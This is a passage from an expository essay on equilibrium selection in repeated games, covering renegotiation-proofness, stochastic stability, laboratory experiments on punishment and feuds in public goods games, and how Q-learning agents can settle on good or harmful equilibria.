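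The threats that enforce harmful rules can fail in the same way. In the game with fines, both players would rather skip a round of mutual fines than go through it, whether the rule is to cooperate or to perform the ritual. If they always skipped it, that threat alone would not sustain either rule.

A ritual can also be enforced through penance, however. Take δ = 0.9 and a ritual that lowers each player's payoff by 1.5. If Ana skips it, she must cooperate in the next round while Ben defects and fines her, which gives her −3 and him 2. She gains 1.5 by skipping but then loses 2.25 after discounting. Ben prefers imposing the penance to returning immediately to the ritual, which gives him −0.5. If he defects without paying to fine her, he saves 1 but then loses 2.25 through his own penance. The ritual is therefore weakly renegotiation-proof, even though it leaves both players worse off than having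 no rule.

Always defecting also meets the weak condition. It prescribes the same thing after every history, so the plan contains no better continuation to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strong version, which also requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium be better for both players at any point. With patient players, only efficient outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma meet it. The strong version also excludes the ritual, because cooperation backed by penance is available and better for both.

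This is close to applying payoff dominance afresh after every history, and it doesn't always give an answer. When two firms compete by undercutting each other's prices, Farrell and Maskin find no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. Under the weak condition, the firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof of the general conditions for weak renegotiation-proofness and repaired the proof by making the conditions slightly more demanding. The penance calculations above don't depend on that proof.

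All of this concerns games with two players. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their concepts are the right ones for games with more players, because some of the players could strike a new deal without the rest.

### Counting mistakes

The principles so far assume players who reason about all the equilibria at once. Evolutionary models instead let a population adjust step by step, with occasional mistakes. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which more successful strategies spread while random mutations keep disturbing the process. H. Peyton Young published a related model the same year. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) summarises their idea: when errors become very rare, the state most robust to them, called stochastically stable, will be observed almost all the time. In two-player games with two strategies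 and two strict equilibria, Young's model selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

For example, ten people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another, each using either grim trigger or always defecting. In every period they look at how many of the ten used each plan and switch to the better reply. Occasionally someone picks the worse plan by mistake.

At δ = 0.8, grim trigger is the better reply if more than a quarter of the group uses it. Three simultaneous mistakes are enough to move the whole group from defection to grim trigger, while moving it back takes eight.

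| δ | Share that grim trigger must exceed | Mistakes to leave always defecting | Mistakes to leave grim trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 67% | 7 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 3 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 2 | 9 |

As mistakes become rare, an event that needs eight of them becomes far less likely than one that needs three. The group therefore spends nearly all its time cooperating at δ = 0.8 and nearly all its time defecting at δ = 0.6, even though cooperation is also an equilibrium there. If people choose only between always defecting and the harmful ritual code from the earlier table, the ritual is also harder to end than to establish, taking six mistakes rather than five.

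Reaching the selected equilibrium can take a very long time. If each person errs 1% of the time, ten defectors at δ = 0.8 will wait about 8,800 periods on average for three simultaneous mistakes. A hundred defectors need 26 simultaneous mistakes, which take more than 10²⁸ periods on average. For a large group that starts out defecting, the prediction is therefore correct only on timescales much longer than a human lifetime.

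Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait can be much shorter if people interact only with their neighbours, because a small cluster can then convert those around it. Noise in learning can also shorten the wait. If people sometimes move towards the worse reply, a single mistake may start a drift out of an equilibrium, although this noise may also change which equilibrium is selected in the long run.

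The count also assumes that mistakes are equally likely whatever the group is doing. Suppose the ten people at δ = 0.8 try the other plan 10% of the time when cooperation is going well, but only 0.05% of the time when everyone is defecting. Eight mistakes under cooperation are then about 25 times as likely as three under defection, so the group spends most of its time defecting. Predicting the outcome therefore requires a theory of why people experiment. Learning algorithms can explore in yet other ways.

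### When history decides

If leaving an equilibrium takes a long time, the starting point may matter more than stochastic stability. *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (Hintze and Adami, 2015) shows how punishment can strengthen this dependence on history. In its model, people meet in groups of five, and each can put 1 unit into a common pool. The pool grows by some multiplier and is then split equally among the group. Without punishment, a contributor gets back a fifth of the multiplier from that unit, so contributing is profitable only if the multiplier is above 5.

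Contributors can also punish those who don't contribute. In the main simulations, a defector loses 0.8 if all four other players punish, and a contributor who punishes four defectors loses 0.2. If every contributor punishes, contributors do better than defectors in Hintze and Adami's equations when the share of defectors is less than r/5 − 0.2, where r is the multiplier.

When players can punish defectors and the multiplier is 3, contributing gives a higher payoff than defecting only if more than 60% of the population contributes. Universal contribution and universal defection are therefore both stable. With a multiplier of 5.5, contributing would give the higher payoff without punishment, whatever the others did. With punishment, it does so only if more than 10% already contribute, because a few punishers among many defectors lose too much by punishing them. So the power to punish can make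 either cooperation or defection stable where it otherwise wouldn't be.

Hintze and Adami tested this with 1,024 simulated agents whose tendencies to contribute and to punish could evolve. When they slowly lowered the multiplier, cooperation gave way to defection at about 4.15. When they slowly raised it again, the population kept defecting well past that point. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. Some hysteresis appeared without punishment, but punishment made it much stronger. Two populations with identical payoffs could therefore behave differently if the multiplier had previously been higher for one and lower for the other.

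Cooperation in the model also undermines itself. When almost everyone contributes, there is hardly anyone to punish, so selection stops favouring punishers and their number drifts. If it drifts low enough, defectors can return, and near the critical multiplier the population may swing between cooperation and defection. The model leaves out the punishment of contributors, so it cannot show whether a harmful rule would be as persistent.

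### Shared expectations

Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate by using details that the payoffs leave out. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Any other place would have worked as well if both had gone there. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, which each person picks because they expect the other to expect it.

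The philosopher David Lewis applied the idea to lasting customs in *Convention* (1969). On his account, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, although a different one could have worked instead. Precedent usually makes it stand out, as when people drive on the left this year because everyone did last year.

In the running example, cooperating in every round is an obvious focal point because it is simple and treats both players alike. Taking turns needs more explanation, which is why Ana and Ben ruined each other's plans earlier. But precedent can make any equilibrium a focal point. If a group has always performed a ritual, its members expect it to continue. Focal points can explain why the ritual persists, but not why a different group has a better custom, unless we know something about each group's history or culture.

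A shared expectation can even sustain a punishment that everyone would like to waive. Farrell and Maskin describe a 1989 model by Geir Asheim in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the established norm. Suppose the norm requires a punishment that hurts both Ana and Ben, and they agree to skip it. Ben can now cheat on the new agreement and then appeal to the norm. He goes unpunished because both players departed from the prescribed punishment, and the norm does not penalise departures that two players make at once. Ana therefore has good reason to refuse if Ben offers to skip the punishment.

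### Equilibria that are hard to find

Players can choose the best equilibrium only if they can find it. A method by Michael Littman and Peter Stone efficiently finds an equilibrium of any infinitely repeated two-player game. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues prove in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that no efficient method can do this for every game with three or more players, even approximately, unless all problems in a class called PPAD can be solved efficiently. PPAD contains search problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game.

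Their proof adds a third player, the kibitzer, to any two-player game. In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the other two and names an alternative move. The player pays the kibitzer the difference if that move would have earned the player more, and the kibitzer pays the player the difference if it would have earned less. Every equilibrium of the repeated three-player game gives all three players 0. The kibitzer's best reply yields exactly 0 only if the other two are playing an equilibrium of the original game, so any method that finds an equilibrium of the repeated game also finds one of the original game.

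The same players can find it hard to carry out a threat. Borgs and colleagues show that even approximating the minmax payoff in a three-player game is NP-hard, so two players may be unable to work out how to punish the third most severely. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) notes that this hardness prevents Littman and Stone's method from extending to larger groups.

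Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute the conclusion. They argue that if computation is hard, it should also be hard for players who might deviate. They assume that players have limited computing power and some memory, and that public-key encryption is secure. If someone deviates, the others exchange a secret key through their moves in the game, then use it to coordinate random-looking punishments that the offender cannot predict. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can efficiently find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players. Shortening the punishments and changing the keys regularly also makes the threats credible.

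Neither result favours bad equilibria over good ones. The hardness proof concerns the most difficult games, and in the prisoner's dilemma anyone can find both grim trigger and permanent defection without a computer. But payoff dominance and renegotiation-proofness assume that players can survey the equilibria and pick the best, and the proof makes this doubtful in complicated games with several players. The proof also limits what learning can achieve. Borgs and colleagues conclude that, under the same assumption about PPAD, no efficient general-purpose strategy for games with three or more players is always a best reply when everyone else uses it.

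## What do people do when they are given the means to punish?

Theories of selection often give different predictions for the same game, and laboratory experiments can show which prediction is closest. In these experiments, people punish far more readily than self-interested players would. They mostly fine those who contribute less than others, and the fines raise contributions even when contributing harms the group. Whether the group becomes richer depends partly on whom people punish and whether those punished can retaliate.

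### Fines in a public goods game

Most of the experiments use a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In the version that *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) made standard, four people each receive 20 tokens per period and decide at the same time how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, who therefore loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Everyone gets 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything.

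Each subject played ten periods of this game and ten periods of a version with fines, in which group members saw each other's contributions and could then assign one another punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's income for that period. The first point against someone cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some subjects stayed in the same group throughout ("partners"), and others changed groups every period ("strangers").

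Subjects fined each other and contributed, even though everyone knew there would be exactly ten periods. Self-interested players, reasoning back from the last period, would have done neither. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, lists Fehr and Gächter's mean contributions, which rose with fines from 3.7 to 11.5 tokens among strangers and from 7.5 to 17 among partners. In the last period with fines, 82.5% of partners contributed their whole endowment. Without fines, between 53% and 75% of subjects contributed nothing in the final period.

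Subjects in this experiment never learned who had fined them, and the order in which the other members appeared on the screen changed every period, so they could not build a reputation or hold a grudge against a particular person. Fehr and Gächter attribute the fines to anger at free riders. If they are right, anger makes the threat of punishment credible without the specially designed strategies used to prove the folk theorems. Many subjects punished even though, unlike players who follow a penal code, they faced no penalty for letting an offence pass.

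### Fines that enforce a harmful norm

Anger at free riders is useful when contributions help the group. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested what happens when contributions don't help. They kept the structure of the game but lowered the return on contributions. In a neutral version, each unit contributed paid 0.25 to each of the four members, so contributing redistributed money without adding any. In a harmful version, each unit paid 0.2 to each member, so a fifth of every contribution was lost.

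The subjects were 232 students at Monash University, in 58 groups that stayed together for 20 rounds. Each received 30 units per round and could contribute up to 20. In half of the groups, a member could also pay 1 unit to take 3 from another. Mean contributions per round were:

| | Without fines | With fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Neutral version** | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| **Harmful version** | 0.7 | 3.4 |

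Of the subjects who could impose fines, 72% did so at least once. Members who contributed more than the average of the other three assigned 1.17 penalty points per round and received 0.35. Those who contributed less than that average assigned 0.47 and received 1.20. The pattern is the same as in experiments where contributions are useful.

In the harmful version, subjects who could fine each other contributed 2.7 units more per round. A fifth of each contributed unit was lost, so over 20 rounds the extra contributions cost each subject 10.8 units, before counting the costs of punishment. This is small next to an endowment of 600 units. The fines themselves seem to have destroyed more. Groups assigned an average of 39 points in the first 19 rounds, and each point destroyed 4 units, or another 39 units per member in total. A few groups account for much of this, since the median group assigned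 only 12 points.

The useless ritual discussed earlier benefited nobody, but in the harmful game each unit that one member contributes still gives 0.2 to each of the others. A punisher therefore recovers the 1 unit that a fine costs if it leads the target to contribute at least 5 more units over the remaining rounds. Abbink and colleagues considered the possibility that some subjects were extorting money from the rest. When asked afterwards why they had punished, subjects most often mentioned fairness and raising contributions, but an extortionist would also want to raise contributions.

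They therefore ran a second experiment to find out whether people thought members ought to contribute. A new group of 115 subjects read the instructions for the harmful game, with or without fines, and rated how socially appropriate each possible contribution was. Each could win $10 by giving the most common rating, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed. More than half rated contributing zero as very inappropriate, although it was the only efficient choice. On average, subjects considered contributions below 5 inappropriate and those above 5 appropriate. They held these views whether or not the instructions mentioned fines.

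Some of the raters saw the first 19 rounds of a real group's play before judging the last round, and they were somewhat more tolerant of contributing nothing. But among the 30 who saw groups with fines, those who saw more punishment condemned contributing nothing more strongly (the rank correlation between punishment and approval of contributing nothing was −0.665). Punishment may reinforce the norm that motivates it, although this is only a correlation in a small sample.

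Abbink and colleagues do not claim to have shown that a social norm caused the behaviour, because the ratings cannot separate a social norm from a moral commitment to generosity. In their sense of the term, people follow a social norm when they comply and punish because they think enough of the others approve, whereas someone with a moral commitment would contribute and punish whatever the others thought. Abbink and colleagues suspect that both motives were present. The difference matters for selection because a group following a social norm has a high-contribution equilibrium and a low-contribution one, and a change in expectations could move it from one to the other. People with a moral commitment would be harder to shift, though they could also be the ones who get a norm started.

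A follow-up makes the effect of fines look less certain. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, used the same harmful rate of return but let members keep the same identifier for all 20 rounds, whereas Abbink and colleagues had reshuffled identifiers every round. They also added rewards, so a member could pay 4 units to give someone 12 or to take 12 away. Mean contributions were 3.9 with neither option, 5.4 with fines, 7.2 with rewards and 10.8 with both. Only the effect of rewards was statistically significant, but with eight or nine groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of fines.

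Some subjects may not have understood that contributing was wasteful. In a second study, Kamijo and colleagues told half the subjects that it was and had them calculate the loss. Without fines or rewards, this reduced mean contributions from 4.7 to 0.4. When both options were available, contributions fell only from 14.0 to 9.3. So confusion seems to explain most of the waste in groups without fines or rewards, but much less of it in groups with both. Members who contributed more received more rewards, and each reward created 8 units. The groups would have done better by rewarding each other and contributing nothing, but they rewarded members for contributing. A harmful custom can apparently survive through profitable rewards for following it, as well as through threats.

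### Punishing the people who contribute

In the experiments so far, most fines went to people who gave too little, but some went to people who gave generously. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with fines in 16 comparable groups of participants around the world and found that the groups differed widely in how often they punished generous people. According to *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to profit from mutual investment, while many students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves.

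In some places, high contributors were punished as much as low contributors, and this antisocial punishment was strong enough to cancel the usual effect of fines on cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. With 16 participant groups, it is hard to tell which features of a society matter. But the experiment shows that the same game, with the same fines, can lead to very different outcomes depending on who plays it, which a selection principle based only on payoffs would miss.

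Antisocial punishment also depends on the game. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) compared two public goods games in Valencia, a city chosen because earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment in southern Europe. Each player had 50 units per round. In the linear game, every unit contributed paid 0.5 to each of the four group members. In the weakest-link game, each member received twice the smallest contribution in the group, so contributions were complements, and a larger contribution from one person was useless unless the others matched it.

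The weakest-link game has many equilibria even without fines. If everyone contributes the same amount, a player who gives 1 unit more loses that unit, and a player who gives 1 unit less saves 1 but loses 2. Any equal contribution is therefore stable, from nothing (each player earns 50) to everything (each earns 100). The game is a stag hunt with many levels, so it tests more directly than the linear game whether fines help people select a good equilibrium.

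Groups in both games played 20 rounds without fines and then 20 rounds with them. A fine cost 2 units and took away 6.

| | Linear game | Weakest-link game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Share of the maximum public good, without fines** | 41% | 53% |
| **Same, with fines** | 60% | 83% |
| **Frequency of antisocial punishment** | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| **Share of the possible gain earned, without fines** | 41% | 46% |
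| **Same, with fines** | 18% | 69% |

Fines made 11 of the 14 weakest-link groups better off and 11 of the 15 linear groups worse off, even though they increased the public good in both games. Players punished low contributors at similar rates in the two games, so the main difference was in antisocial punishment. People who had given more than the others cut back in the next round of the linear game, but kept giving in the weakest-link game, even though everything they gave above the minimum was lost. Low contributors in the weakest-link game then moved up towards them.

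Fatas and Mateu point out that a low contributor in the weakest-link game gains nothing from the generosity of others. Such a player may contribute little because they expect little from the others, and being fined lets them learn that the others want more. If so, fines helped by changing expectations, and a stronger threat could make a good equilibrium more likely in the same way, without creating a new one. Every group played without fines first, so part of the improvement may come from experience. This is less likely because provision had levelled off in the last ten rounds before fines were introduced.

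Antisocial punishment also increases when people cannot predict how much a fine will take from its target. For *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) recruited 320 people from 41 countries to play an online public goods game in groups that changed every round. In the control condition, each unit spent on a fine took 3 units from the target. In the noisiest condition, it took a random amount between 0 and 6, averaging 3.

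In this condition, the chance that a player punished someone in a given round rose from 35% to 53%. Average spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units, and the share of players who contributed at least 8 of their 10 units fell from 62% to 31%. The average payoff per round fell from 10.1 to 5.6. Players would have received 10 each if nobody had contributed or punished, so even reliable fines brought almost no net benefit here, and noisy ones left players much worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

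The noise in this experiment affected the size of the penalty. Players still knew exactly who had contributed what, unlike the players in Wolitzky's example who punish offences that nobody committed. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that unpredictable penalties seem unfair and provoke spite. They did not test this explanation, but they found that people punished both contributors and non-contributors more after receiving heavier punishment in the previous round. Because the groups had changed, any revenge would have reached the original punisher only by luck.

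### When people can punish back

Outside the laboratory, people often know who punished them. Nikiforakis added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's design, in which group members learned how many punishment points each of the others had assigned them and could pay to punish those people in return. Labels changed every period, so members could identify a punisher only until the period ended.

Among partners, contributions averaged 8.4 tokens with punishment and counter-punishment, compared with 3.5 without either. But with both options available, contributions fell from about 12 tokens at the start to about 3 at the end, whereas they had risen in Fehr and Gächter's partner groups. Among strangers, these options raised the average contribution in two sessions and lowered it in the third. Groups earned less with them than without any punishment in nine of the ten periods among strangers and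 in six of the ten among partners.

Subjects retaliated against only 25% of fines among strangers and 30% among partners, but the prospect of retaliation apparently deterred others from punishing. Subjects imposed fewer fines than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even though there was more free riding. The fines also had less effect, as only about 30% of people contributed more after being fined, compared with 78% of strangers and 89% of partners in the earlier experiment.

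In one partner group, three members contributed all 20 tokens for most of the experiment, while the fourth never contributed more than 13. The three each made little use of fines, and from the seventh period they cut their own contributions substantially. In another group, one member spent heavily on punishment, assigning 77 points in all, without getting the others to cooperate.

*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) reports that when players could punish those who had punished them, cooperation broke down and groups earned less than they would have without punishment. It attributes counter-punishment partly to strategy and partly to a wish for revenge. A player known for retaliating may receive fewer fines, but the changing labels in this design limited players' ability to build such a reputation.

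Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, observed the motives more directly. In half of their groups, each of the four players was a team of three students who chatted for a minute before every decision. Two coders read the chats and classified the reasons the students gave. Suggestions to punish a low contributor and expressions of anger or enjoyment predicted first fines. The only reliable predictor of counter-punishment was a team's emotional reason for hitting back at another team that had punished it.

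Teams behaved much like individuals. The option to punish and counter-punish did not significantly increase contributions or earnings over 15 periods for either group. Initial fines mostly went to low contributors, but people who punished a low contributor faced about as much counter-punishment as people who punished a generous one, so targets did not seem to consider whether they deserved the fine. As in Nikiforakis's experiment, the labels changed each period, so people could retaliate against a known punisher only within the same period.

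### Feuds

A feud requires more than one act of retaliation, so Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, let participants' behaviour determine the number of rounds of punishment. Participants recognised the danger of feuds and mostly avoided starting them. When a feud could carry over from one period to the next, they punished free riders much less, and both cooperation and earnings gradually fell below those of groups in which nobody could take revenge.

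The benefits of punishment may take time to appear, because groups that have learned to cooperate need fewer fines. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) therefore uses a longer experiment of 30 periods, with ten groups in each of three conditions. The first condition had no punishment, and the second had one anonymous stage of fines in each period. In the third, members kept the same labels throughout, everyone saw who had fined whom, and new stages of fines followed as long as people kept punishing and could afford to.

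| | No punishment | One anonymous stage | Open-ended, punishers known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Mean contribution (out of 20)** | 5.2 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| **Earnings per period, first half** | 23.5 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| **Earnings per period, second half** | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |
| **Punishment points per period, first half** | none | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| **Punishment points per period, second half** | none | 0.29 | 0.80 |

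Both kinds of punishment kept contributions well above the level without punishment. With anonymous fines, the need to punish then declined and groups earned more. With open-ended punishment, spending on fines stayed high, and earnings in the second half were not significantly higher than without punishment. Two groups with long-running feuds account for most of the difference in spending. The result therefore describes a risk for some groups rather than what typically happens, and ten groups per condition are too few to estimate that risk well.

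Feuds were much more common in *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012). Students in groups of four decided whether to contribute 1 euro to a public good, then went through five rounds of fines in which everyone could see who had punished whom. They played three such periods, each with new partners. Fehl and colleagues counted a vendetta whenever one person punished another, the other retaliated, and the first punished again. They found 71 vendettas, about one per group in each period, compared with 0.03 per group in Nikiforakis and Engelmann's experiment.

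A first fine was less likely to start a vendetta when it seemed deserved. When a contributor fined a non-contributor, a vendetta followed 23% of the time, compared with about half the time for other first fines, such as those that non-contributors imposed on contributors. Almost half of the vendettas stopped only because there were no more rounds. People who took part in a vendetta earned 10.44 euros on average, while those who never did earned 17.05 euros. A few subjects waited for what they expected to be the last round and punished heavily then, when nobody could retaliate.

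Despite the feuding, the share of people who contributed rose from 48% in the first period to 72% in the third. Fehl and colleagues think this rise came from the first round of fines, which mainly hit non-contributors. So retaliation does not always destroy cooperation. Andrighetto et al. also found no sign that counter-punishment lowered cooperation when participants kept fixed identifiers, but their comparison groups came from earlier experiments.

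Fehl and colleagues also had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma followed by five rounds of fines. The pairs were much more peaceful, with only 12 vendettas in 105 pairings. But about 80% of the players cooperated from the start, which left little to punish. Players in pairs also had to choose between no fine and a fine of 1.50 euros, more than anyone could gain from the game itself, while group members could impose much smaller fines. The comparison therefore can't show that pairs are less prone to feuds than groups.

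The experiments differ in what people could find out about who had punished them:

| Experiment | What targets knew about their punisher | Main result with punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fehr and Gächter | Nothing | Contributions rose sharply |
| Abbink and colleagues | Nothing | Harmful contributions rose |
| Fatas and Mateu | Nothing | Earnings rose in the weakest-link game and fell in the linear one |
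| Salahshour and colleagues | Nothing, and groups changed every round | Noisy fines lowered contributions and earnings |
| Nikiforakis | A label that lasted one period | Contributions declined over time |
| Kamei and Tabero | A label that lasted one period | No significant gain |
| Fehl and colleagues | An alias that lasted through five rounds of fines | Contributions rose, but people in vendettas lost heavily |
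| Engelmann and Nikiforakis, open-ended condition | A label that lasted all 30 periods | Contributions rose, but earnings did not rise significantly |

Hiding the punisher's identity seems to protect earnings more reliably than contributions, though the linear groups in Valencia show that it does not always protect earnings. None of these comparisons completely isolates the effect of identity. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment, for example, the groups that knew their punishers also had more opportunities to punish. Anonymity also protects people who enforce a harmful norm just as well as those who enforce a good one, a drawback that is not visible in the useful versions of the game.

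### Do people cooperate whenever cooperation is an equilibrium?

The public goods experiments had a fixed number of rounds, so purely selfish players would have had only one way to play the linear games. To study how people choose among the many equilibria of a repeated game, experimenters use a prisoner's dilemma that continues after each round with a known probability, δ.

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette ran such an experiment in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). Their subjects played many repeated games in succession, with changing partners. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 points, the cooperator got 12, and mutual defection gave 25 each. Mutual cooperation gave 32, 40 or 48, depending on the treatment, and δ was either 1/2 or 3/4. The δ at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and the higher one at which grim trigger becomes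 risk dominant against always defecting, follow from these payoffs:

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Equilibrium from δ = | Risk dominant from δ = |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

With a payoff of 40, cooperation is an equilibrium at both δ = 1/2 and δ = 3/4, but it is risk dominant only at the higher value. Cooperation fell to low levels as subjects gained experience in games where it was not an equilibrium, and it could stay low even where it was. It became common only when mutual cooperation paid well and the game was likely to continue, and risk dominance alone did not ensure this.

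Dal Bó and Fréchette later pooled data from many experiments of this kind in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018). They found that people cooperate more when cooperation is an equilibrium, but most may still not cooperate. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is a good choice even for someone quite unsure what the other player will do. For the running example, this suggests people would behave very differently at δ = 0.51 and δ = 0.8, although cooperation is an equilibrium at both.

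This counts against payoff dominance as a description of what people do, since payoff dominance selects cooperation in both cases. Matthias Blonski, Axel Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo had tested this in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2011) by changing payoffs in ways that affect the two thresholds differently. Where the thresholds predicted different changes in cooperation, the results matched the one that accounts for the risk of cooperating with a defector.

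According to the earlier calculation, fines should make cooperation less risky. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Anna Dreber and colleagues added them to a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continued with probability 3/4 after each round. In each round, players could cooperate, defect or pay to punish. The option to punish increased cooperation but not the average payoff, because the punishment used up the gains. The highest earners rarely punished anyone. They could already answer a defection by defecting, which cost them much less.

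## Which equilibria can simple learning algorithms reach, and which do they favour?

A simple learning algorithm starts with a table of numbers and adjusts it to the payoffs it receives. It lacks the anger, habits and sense of fairness that people bring to an experiment, so any cooperation has to come from the game and the learning rule. Such algorithms can settle on almost any equilibrium, good or bad, if they start close enough to it. From other starting points, the outcome depends on factors that equilibrium analysis leaves out, such as how fast the algorithms update and when they try other actions.

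### Learning from a table of values

Most of this research uses Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for each move in each situation, where the situation is usually what both players did in the last round. The entry estimates the total discounted payoff from making that move now and the best moves afterwards. These totals are not multiplied by 1 − δ, so in the running prisoner's dilemma example with δ = 0.8, cooperating for ever is worth 10 and defecting for ever is worth 5.

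After each round, the learner corrects the entry for the move it has just made:

new entry = old entry + α × (payoff + δ × best entry in the new situation − old entry)

The step size α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.1 and the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation is 10. The learner defects against a cooperator and gets 3. If the best entry in the new situation is 5, the new estimate is 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the entry moves a tenth of the way from 10 to 7, which makes it 9.7.

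The learner usually makes the move with the highest entry. With a small probability ε, it picks a move at random so that it can discover when a neglected move has become better. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner ends up with the right values if it tries every move often enough and its environment follows fixed rules.

Two learners break that condition for each other. Ana's learner may find that defecting pays while Ben's learner is still cooperating. Ben's learner then loses by cooperating and starts to defect, but Ana's table still reflects its earlier cooperation. When her learner adjusts, Ben's table becomes out of date too. The two may cycle or otherwise fail to settle.

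One way to remove the difficulty is to let the players learn in turns. In the model of Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, one player keeps a fixed strategy while the other learns the best reply to it, and then they swap. This is best-response updating. A player who remembers one round and never randomises has 16 possible strategies, one for each way of assigning a move to the four possible outcomes of the last round. Only three of them can be the best reply to themselves over a range of discount factors:

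- **Always defect**, at any δ.
- **Grim trigger**, which in this one-round version cooperates only if both players cooperated last time. The running example requires δ above 1/2.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift**, also known as Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise.

Against Pavlov, a defector gains 1 unit and then suffers one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. In the running example, the defector loses exactly 1 unit in that round, which discounting makes smaller than the gain. So Pavlov is not an equilibrium there for any δ below 1, though it can be one if mutual cooperation has a higher payoff. Tit for tat is ruled out for the same reason that it fails subgame perfection.

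### Almost any equilibrium is learnable from nearby

Real learners seldom take turns updating. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) study Q-learners that all update at once, without coordinating when they explore. They prove that if the Q-tables start close enough to those of a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium with finite memory, and the learning steps are small enough, the learners' preferred moves stay at that equilibrium for ever with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

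Strictness provides a margin for error, because in every situation the equilibrium move is better than the next best by a definite amount. Tables that start near the equilibrium values therefore rank the moves correctly, so each learner faces an opponent whose behaviour is fixed apart from its random experiments. Against such an opponent, Q-learning pulls the entries towards their correct values. The experiments still disturb the entries, but when the steps are small, these disturbances rarely add up to enough to reverse a ranking.

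To show which payoffs such equilibria can produce, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues adapt a folk theorem that Mehmet Barlo, Guilherme Carmona and Hamid Sabourian published in 2016 for players with finite memory. They lengthen its punishments by one round to make the equilibria strict. Patient players can then come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the pure minmax, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to without randomising. The result uses the pure minmax because a learner that always favours the action with the highest entry cannot generally learn to randomise a punishment in the right proportions.

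A similar theorem holds for gradient-type learners, which store probabilities instead of values and shift them towards strategies that would have earned more than average. If they start near the same equilibria, they also converge to them with high probability, except that their responses may differ in situations that never arise. These differences don't affect what they earn.

Bad equilibria are learnable in the same sense. One example is the useless ritual that lowers each player's payoff by 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma with fines, at δ = 0.9. The penal code that enforces it needs only one round of memory. Players perform the ritual if both performed it last round or both have just completed the round of fines, and otherwise they defect and fine. The equilibrium is strict because, as calculated earlier, every departure loses more than it gains. Two Q-learners that start close enough to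 it will very probably keep performing the ritual, although their Q-tables could in principle have held the cooperative code instead.

These results are all local. The theorem does not show how large the neighbourhood of each equilibrium is, or where learners go if they start outside all of these neighbourhoods. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that algorithmic collusion is "an inherent feature" of learning by several agents at once, but a local result cannot establish this. They also suggest that the relative size of an equilibrium's basin of attraction could measure how likely learners are to reach it, and they leave calculating those sizes to future work.

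### How slow updating changes the odds

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on the basins for a small version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners take into account only whether both players cooperated last round. That leaves four strategies: always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger, and a reversed grim trigger that defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates otherwise.

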